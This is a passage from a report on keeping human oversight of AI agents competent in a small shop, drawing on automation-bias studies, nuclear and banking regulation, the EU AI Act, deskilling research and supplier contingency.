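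Recent experiments with doctors support Green's doubts. They measure automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

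| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

Explanations may not help much either. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw images highlighting what had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

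General training in AI does not remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT's advice without planted errors and scored about 85% on six cases. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored about 73%. The trial was small and had no untrained comparison group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

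All three experiments contained far more wrong advice than a good product would give. They also tested doctors on single cases, whereas an engineer who doubts an agent's code can run it. Green's argument is therefore stronger for the fraud model, whose mistakes may never be discovered, than for the refund module. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

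*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an analysis of 106 experiments, helps to explain the mixed results. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. The shop's reviewer probably can't beat the fraud model at spotting patterns in thousands of requests, but she can telephone a customer or remember that a courier strike has delayed half of this week's returns.

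Green proposes that a government agency be allowed to use an algorithm only after it has published evidence that the proposed oversight works and the public has reviewed and approved its case. A private operator has no such public process, but it can still test its overseers before relying on them.

### Three established models

Regulators faced the problem of competent oversight long before coding agents existed. British nuclear regulation, American bank supervision and the EU's AI Act each deal with it differently:

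| | British nuclear sites | Models in American banks | High-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know? | The licensed company's own organisation | Experts independent enough to criticise the model | The people assigned to oversee the system |
| What must they know? | Why the design is safe, and enough to judge work they buy | The model's assumptions, limits and performance | What the system can and can't do, and how to interpret and override it |
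| How do they show it? | Documents before licensing, records of posts and skills, inspections | Validation reports, a list of models, internal audit | Mainly through documents and the choice of overseers |
| What if they buy the work in? | The company must still specify and supervise it | The bank must still validate the model | The supplier provides instructions and controls, and the buyer provides competent people |
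| Is it binding? | Yes, through the site licence | No | Yes, but the main duties start in December 2027 or later |

### The intelligent customer

A company that runs a nuclear site may buy much of its engineering from contractors, but it holds the licence and remains responsible for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which grants licences in Britain, expects the company to be an "intelligent customer", which means knowing enough to specify the work it needs, supervise it and judge the result. ONR has a guide for its inspectors on the subject, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024).

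ONR uses the term "core safety capability" for the knowledge, experience and resources that a company must keep in-house. These should be enough for the company to control nuclear safety at all times. They include the intelligent customer and design authority roles.

In 2003, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency set out the idea of a design authority in a report known as INSAG-19. A nuclear plant can run for decades, during which its owners modify it and its designers retire or go out of business. The group therefore advised each operator to make a designated part of its organisation responsible for knowing the design and the reasons behind it, and for approving changes. A design authority addresses the same problem that Naur described in software.

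The design authority can rely on outside firms, called responsible designers, to maintain specialised knowledge of particular systems, as long as it can judge their work. ONR treats the design authority as a collective capability made up of what people in various posts know, so no single expert has to know everything.

A company has to demonstrate all this before it can operate. ONR expects a licence applicant to submit a document showing that it has the management, safety arrangements and resources to run the site. The Nuclear Institute's *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025) explains how to record which capabilities a company keeps, which it outsources, and how many people and what skills each activity needs. ONR's inspectors then look for enough qualified people, with enough time, to do the company's own work and supervise its contractors.

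The shop can treat its coding agent as a contractor. Before the agent writes a new refund module, someone on staff should be able to specify that each refund goes out only once. Afterwards, she should be able to check what happens when the payment provider doesn't reply. But unlike a human contractor, the agent can't act as a responsible designer who answers questions about the work for years, so the shop has to maintain the detailed knowledge itself or pay someone else to.

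The shop can't afford a whole department for this, as a nuclear company can. A reasonable small version would be two engineers who know the refund module and a written record of why it works as it does. ONR's guidance also reflects regulators' judgement and experience, and doesn't measure how many accidents the arrangement prevents.

### Effective challenge

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they might lose. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on the risks of these models. The central idea of the guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, was effective challenge, meaning criticism from informed people who can get a model changed.

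On April 17, 2026, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that many articles on AI governance still cite. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a replacement, SR 26-2, the same day.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of effective challenge. The challengers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made. A junior analyst who finds a serious error but can't get anyone to correct it has the expertise and independence but lacks the standing and influence.

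According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, so independence doesn't require a separate department. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should pay more attention to the model's limits and consider restricting its use. Internal audit checks whether this process is rigorous, without repeating the validation.

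A bank that buys a model may never see its code or training data, but it should still learn how the model works in principle, what data its developers used and how well it performs. The bank can pay outsiders to validate the model, as long as it supervises them and uses what they find.

The guidance has little force compared with the nuclear rules. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

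The guidance also leaves out most of the components this report is about. If the shop were a large bank, the guidance would cover its statistical fraud model but not its refund module, because ordinary rule-based software doesn't count as a model, whoever wrote it. It also wouldn't cover the payment agent, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

For anything outside its scope, the guidance only tells banks to base controls on their own risk management practices. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes this for leaving bankers to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Until they issue something more specific, banks and shops can voluntarily apply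 effective challenge to their agents.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use them. From February 2025, it required both to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the high-risk duties, also weakened this requirement when it entered into force on July 27, 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

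The amended text, quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes this as a pragmatic adjustment. An operator can now comply by offering suitable training, even if some staff learn little from it. A course certificate is weak evidence of competence anyway, given how the trained doctors in Pakistan performed.

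Articles 14 and 26 demand more, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Sterz and colleagues point out that this list omits understanding the system's input, which can matter just as much. A reviewer might interpret a credit score correctly but not realise that somebody had entered the applicant's monthly income as her yearly income.

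In the 2024 text that Sterz and colleagues discuss, Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A company that buys a recruitment system can therefore expect its supplier to provide instructions and a way to stop the system, but has to find someone competent to use them. For remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data, an especially sensitive use, at least two competent people normally have to confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

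The Omnibus postponed these duties along with the other high-risk ones. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Until then, the weaker duty in Article 4 is the only one of the three that applies.

Even after those dates, the Act will leave a gap. Someone who uses a coding agent is using an AI system, so her employer must support her AI literacy. But the refund module that the agent writes follows fixed rules and probably isn't an AI system itself. In that case, the Act's articles on human oversight wouldn't require anyone at the shop to understand it.

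### Hiring the competence

An operator without enough expertise may hope to buy it from an outside auditor or an embedded evaluator, a specialist from another organisation who works inside the operator for months. The nuclear and banking models both allow some of this. ONR accepts that embedded contractors can form part of a company's core safety capability, and banks can use outside validators.

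Outsiders may know more than anyone on staff about a type of failure, and their careers don't depend on the manager whose project they criticise. METR and Redwood Research's findings about the attack on Hugging Face are more credible than OpenAI's own account would have been, but OpenAI limited which dates the two organisations examined. Outsiders who depend on the operator for access and fees may be less independent than they appear.

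An audit also goes out of date. If the shop's agents produce 30,000 lines of code a week, they will have produced 390,000 more by the time a quarterly auditor returns. She also won't be there if something breaks at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. An embedded evaluator solves much of this by seeing changes as they happen, but the longer she stays and the more she helps, the more she is checking her own advice.

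Neither can help an operator that ignores what they find. The Post Office went on defending Horizon for years after the accountants it had hired reported defects. Someone at the operator has to understand a finding well enough to see why it matters, and have the power to act on it.

An outsider can therefore supply independence and specialist knowledge, but can't replace the person who decides what to do. An embedded evaluator comes closer if she has the same access as staff, can stop the component or report directly to the board, and will stay long enough to train a successor. A customer or regulator can test how much the operator depends on her by asking its staff to explain her most serious finding without her in the room. If none of them can, the operator isn't competent to use her report.

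### A checklist with evidence

Anyone judging an operator's oversight can ask for evidence of six things. These six draw on the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, the nuclear industry's attention to time and named posts, and the banks' requirement that challengers be able to get something changed.

| Requirement | Good evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | The owner and a deputy can each say what they answer for | A committee, or a vacant post |
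| Demonstrated knowledge | Recent results from tests with planted faults | A course certificate or years of service |
| Time | The number of decisions a day, and the measured length of a careful check | A policy that somebody reviews everything |
| Information | Original records that the overseer can open herself | The component's summary of its own work |
| Authority to stop the component | The last time she stopped it, or a rehearsal, and how managers reacted | A stop button in the manual |
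| Independence | An objection of hers that changed something, and pay that doesn't depend on approving things | A separate box on the organisation chart |

The results shouldn't be averaged. An operator that meets five of the six requirements scores 83%, but if the missing one is the authority to stop the component, its overseer can't intervene when the component fails. The standard for each requirement should still depend on the component. For the sales reporting tool, a named owner who knows how to restore the last version may be all the shop needs.

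Small operators will struggle most with independence. In a company of six, the person who checks the payment code may work closely with the person who wrote it. The company can exchange reviews with another small company, or pay an outsider to examine its most dangerous component twice a year. It should also tell customers who ask that the check is not fully independent.

An overseer who has never rejected a case may have an excellent component, or she may no longer be checking its output. A rejection quota would make matters worse, because she would have to reject good cases to meet it. A better test is to give her some cases known to be wrong and count how many she catches.

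### A team that passes on paper

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 120 payments a day, and one reviewer approves them. The shop's policy names her as the owner and her manager as the deputy. She has completed a course on AI, her screen shows the agent's reasons for each payment, and she has a button that stops the agent. She works in finance, so she is independent of the engineers who installed it. An assessor checking only for documents would pass her on all six requirements.

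An eight-hour day gives her four minutes for each payment if she never takes a break. Lunch, messages and meetings take 90 minutes, which leaves three and a quarter minutes for each.

The assessor times a careful check. Opening the order, reading the customer's messages and comparing the bank details with those on file takes ten minutes. At that speed, the reviewer can check 39 payments in her remaining 390 minutes. The other 81 get a glance at best. If she divides her time equally among all 120, none gets a careful check.

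In those three minutes, she mostly reads the agent's own explanation. If the agent has confused two customers with the same name, its explanation will convincingly describe the wrong customer's complaint. The original order is in another system that takes her a minute to open, so she usually doesn't check it.

She has the authority to stop the agent, but she also has good reasons not to. She stopped it once, in spring, when several payments looked odd. The payments turned out to be correct, 70 customers waited an extra day, and her manager asked her to check with him first next time. Her annual bonus also depends partly on how quickly customers receive their money.

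Over 20 working days, a reviewer approved 2,400 payments proposed by an AI agent and rejected none. If 1% of payments were wrong, she would have seen about 24 errors. If she caught half of them, she would have rejected about 12, and the chance of her rejecting none would be around 6 in a million. So either the agent's error rate is far below 1% or she catches far fewer than half of its errors, and her approval record can't show which.

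To measure how many errors the reviewer catches, the assessor plants ten wrong payments over two weeks, while a separate control holds the money. The reviewer catches two. With only ten cases, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Even at the top of that range, she misses more than four errors in ten.

The shop could hire more reviewers. Carefully checking 120 payments takes 1,200 minutes a day. Three people have 1,170 minutes between them, so the shop would need a fourth person or a slightly shorter check. Hiring more reviewers might be worthwhile if the payments were large, but it could easily cost more than the agent saves.

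A cheaper solution is to reduce the number of payments that need judgement. A short program that an engineer has read and tested could approve any payment that returns money to the customer's original card, provided that the total refunded never exceeds the price of the order and no refund goes out twice. If 85 of the 120 payments qualify, the reviewer has 35 left, which take her 350 minutes. The program can't tell whether a customer deserves a refund, so the shop should also set a daily limit on what the program approves and check a few of those payments by hand.

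The shop should change the reviewer's job as well. Her screen should show the original order first, and reveal the agent's reasons only after she has recorded her own view. Green notes that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve the result. The shop should also stop counting speed toward her bonus, and let her stop the agent without asking anyone. If she stops it wrongly, her manager should treat the day's delay as a normal part of having a reviewer.

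After a month, the assessor can plant another ten wrong payments among those that still reach her. If she misses most of them again, the shop should stop counting her approval as a control and limit the agent to amounts the shop can afford to lose.

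## Keeping the skills and the AI access that oversight depends on

After its changes, the shop has a reviewer who checks 35 payments a day and two engineers who can repair the refund module. Both arrangements can weaken even if nobody makes a mistake. People get less practice as AI takes over more of the work, and they can lose access to the AI tools they rely on.

### How automation removes the practice it depends on

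Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained how operators lose their skills in industrial plants where computers have taken over routine control. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that people keep only by using them. An experienced worker who adjusts a process by hand makes few moves, and the output settles smoothly at its new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. A formerly experienced worker who has spent years watching a screen may perform like the beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge expected little from classroom teaching without practical exercises, since people learn how a process behaves by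 acting on it and seeing the result.

The worker usually has to take over when something is already wrong, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day. She also doesn't know what the process has been doing. People who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out.

Watching an automated system doesn't keep an operator ready to take over. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as the computer makes them.

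Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Suppose the shop has 20 incidents a year that need a diagnosis, shared among eight engineers, so each handles two or three. If an AI tool correctly diagnoses 70% of them, the engineers are left with the six it got wrong, and each engineer gets one about every 16 months.

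Bainbridge's argument applies less strictly to software. Part of the skill she described is physical timing, but a software engineer can often switch a module off and take time to think. The engineer can also practise on an exact copy of the refund module, while a refinery can't be copied this way. Bainbridge also assumed that people would keep handling the hard cases. If AI tools become better at those too, the shop will need its engineers less often, but somebody will still have to decide whether to act on a tool's answer.

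### Learning something new with AI

The workers Bainbridge described had run their plants by hand before the computers arrived, and she warned that later generations would lack that experience. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much programmers learn when they have AI from the start.

The 52 participants had all programmed in Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of them a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

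Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 implied by Anthropic's averages. A gap of either size is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance, though four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

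The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. A plausible reason for the gap is that participants with AI had fewer errors to learn from. The median participant with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the median participant without AI.

Some people learned a lot with the assistant all the same:

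| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
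| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, and they took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But these groups are tiny, and Shen and Tamkin formed them after watching the recordings. People who ask good questions may learn quickly anyway. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the scores.

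The session took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study can't show whether the gap would last for months. Shen and Tamkin also didn't compare the assistant with help from a colleague. They expect coding agents to reduce learning further, since agents leave the person less to do, but they tested only a chat assistant. The result does run against Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company sells coding tools.

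### Losing a skill one already has

Experts can also get worse at something they once did well. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used it on some dates but not others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

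In the three months before the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the fall. The patients also changed somewhat, although the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could happen if those centres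 had earlier had a few unusually good months.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The difference is not statistically significant after adjustment, but AI has typically raised detection in randomised trials, so a rate this low suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed.

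Lack of practice is also a poor explanation for the fall. The doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and each had done more than 2,000 in their career. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to a prompt become less focused and motivated without it. If they are right, the shop can't protect its engineers' skills just by scheduling a few days without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning that covers work up to the Polish study, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way. A later trial is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI system. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least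 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. The trial could still have missed a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and that group had gained many months of ordinary practice, which could have hidden some decline.

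Both results could be correct. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, engineers who lose their AI tools for months may recover their skills, but an engineer whose tool suddenly stops responding wouldn't have had time to readjust.

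The medical evidence on beginners is thin. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines randomised trials in which trainees found more adenomas with AI. None of those trials tested the trainees later without AI, so they can't show whether the trainees learned to find more on their own.

### What Anthropic's engineers noticed

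Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude. They had to supervise the rest, and some worried that relying on Claude was weakening the skills they needed to supervise it. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", with a problem that only someone with experience would have seen. Of those surveyed, 55% used Claude every day to fix errors in code, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap.

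Other engineers thought they were gaining more than they lost. They took on database and user interface work they would previously have been afraid to try. Some used Claude only where they still fully understood what it was doing, which reduces the problem but also limits how much they can delegate.

Nobody tested these engineers, so their worries don't prove that their skills declined. They also work for the company that sells Claude. But they are experienced and had early access to the tools, and they still saw a conflict between using AI heavily and remaining able to check it, so operators shouldn't assume that only careless or junior staff will face it.

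### Where the next experts will come from

Some engineers at Anthropic also found that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions, because people now went to Claude first. A junior who asks Claude may get a faster answer, but the senior engineer no longer finds out what the junior doesn't understand, and has fewer chances to mention things the junior didn't know to ask about, such as the finance team's monthly report.

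New engineers at the shop used to start with small repairs, and after a few years they knew the payment code. Agents now make most of those repairs. If the shop also stops hiring beginners, it will save money for as long as its current engineers stay. It can later try to hire experts trained by other companies, but that won't work if those companies have stopped hiring beginners too. An outside expert also won't know why the shop's refund limit is £50.

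AI could also make training quicker. A junior can ask it as many questions as she likes, and in Shen and Tamkin's study, the participants who asked the assistant about concepts did well on the quiz. The shop can therefore let juniors use AI, but it has to give them some work for the sake of learning, even when an agent could finish it sooner. For example, a junior could find the cause of a fault herself and explain it to a senior engineer before letting an agent write the repair.

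Waiting for an expert to resign before training a successor is risky. Suppose it takes two years to learn the payment code well and, as before, each engineer has a 15% chance of leaving each year. If one of the two experts leaves and the shop only then starts training a replacement, there is a 28% chance that the other expert will leave before the replacement is ready. If a third person already knows the code when the first expert leaves, the chance of losing both remaining experts within two years is about 8%, or higher if colleagues tend to leave together.

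### When the AI itself becomes unavailable

A team that doesn't understand a component can ask an AI tool to explain it. But if nobody on staff could give the same explanation, the team can't get one when the tool is unavailable.

An operator can lose a tool because of a dispute between other companies. Cursor, a coding tool, lets users choose among AI models from several suppliers. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor in August 2026, and on August 28 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that OpenAI doubted SpaceX would respect its terms of service and said other Elon Musk companies had violated contracts. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of November 12, which would give users 76 days' notice, and said Cursor would not get its future models.

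Most users had alternatives. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic and that he was talking to OpenAI about a solution, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* explains that users could switch to another supplier's model, install OpenAI's own coding extension, or connect Cursor to a separately paid OpenAI account. The last option would preserve chat and ordinary agent requests but not autocomplete, background agents or automations. A team that had built its incident response around one of those automations would have to rebuild that process.

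Eleven weeks is generous notice, since an outage or a suspension can begin without any. The disruption depends on what the staff can do without the AI. In the earlier recovery-time example, losing the AI adds about two and a half hours to each incident that needs a diagnosis if the team doesn't understand its components, but only about a quarter of an hour if it does.

Still, a model is easier to replace than a person. An engineer who resigns takes with her whatever she remembers but never wrote down. A model mostly works out its explanation from the code and records it receives, so another model with the same files may explain the component just as well. A second supplier is therefore a remedy if the shop keeps the important information in its own files rather than in the first tool's saved conversations or settings. The second model also has to be good enough, because a weaker one may misread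 code that a stronger one wrote.

### An upkeep routine

The shop can protect its skills and its access to AI with a routine like this, starting with the components that could do the most harm.

1. **Practise without AI.** Bainbridge suggested letting plant workers control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. An engineer could spend an hour a week finding a planted fault by herself. In real incidents that aren't urgent, she can write down her own diagnosis before she looks at the AI's. Some radiologists work this way, reading a scan first and seeing the AI's marks afterwards.
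2. **Rotate the difficult cases.** The shop can keep a list of who last diagnosed a fault in each critical component and give the next one to whoever has waited longest. The expert sits beside her and answers questions but doesn't touch the keyboard.
3. **Run drills with the AI switched off.** Every three months, the shop runs one of its incident rehearsals without AI. It has to block access to the tools, because asking people not to use them isn't enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so in the second pilot, after explicit warnings.
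4. **Train successors early.** For every component that only one or two people can repair, the shop names the next person and gives her time to learn it. She is ready when she can pass a comprehension gate on a difficult change and repair a planted fault without help.
5. **Keep a second supplier ready.** The shop sets up the account, permissions and payment in advance, and stores its instructions for agents as ordinary files that any model can read. Every three months, it asks the second model questions about the refund module to which the engineers already know the answers. It should also check that the two suppliers don't depend on the same coding tool or cloud service. For its most critical components, it could keep a model that runs on its own machines, which no supplier can switch off.

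Drills should vary. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised training people in general strategies as well as set responses. An engineer who has memorised the steps for double refunds may not know what to do when refunds stop arriving. Bainbridge also thought it absurd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She warned against making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The shop should therefore plant its faults in copies and tell everyone afterwards which ones it planted.

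The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Practice without AI | Bainbridge's argument about disuse; the medical results are mixed, and the Polish doctors' detection fell although they kept practising |
| Own diagnosis before the AI's | Reviewers of radiology studies argue that it preserves skill, but did not measure this |
| Rotating difficult cases | Advice only |
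| Drills | Airlines train pilots for failures in simulators; no trial in software or medicine described here tested drills without AI |
| Early successors | Advice, plus the arithmetic of staff turnover |
| Second supplier | Advice; the Cursor dispute shows why an operator might need one |

The radiology recommendation comes from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*. In that study, reading the scan before looking at the AI's marks added an average of 78 seconds per case, although the difference could be due to chance. An engineer with a fault that can wait until Monday could spend even 20 minutes working on it before using the AI, but during a live payment failure she should use the AI at once.

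If each of eight engineers practices for an hour a week, the shop takes 2.5% of their 40-hour week from other work. It could reduce that time by including only the people responsible for critical components. It can also adjust how often they practice based on its own results. If engineers find faults about as quickly three months after their last unaided repair as they do after one month, weekly practice is probably more than they need.

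If a team still fails the drill after months of practice, the shop can simplify the component, or switch it off whenever the AI is unavailable, as it could with automatic refunds. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and cheap. She also held that nobody should build a plant whose process can fail within seconds if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The shop should be equally strict about its payment ledger, which it can't switch off without halting sales. If its engineers can't keep the ledger safe without AI, the shop should replace it with one they can keep safe themselves.
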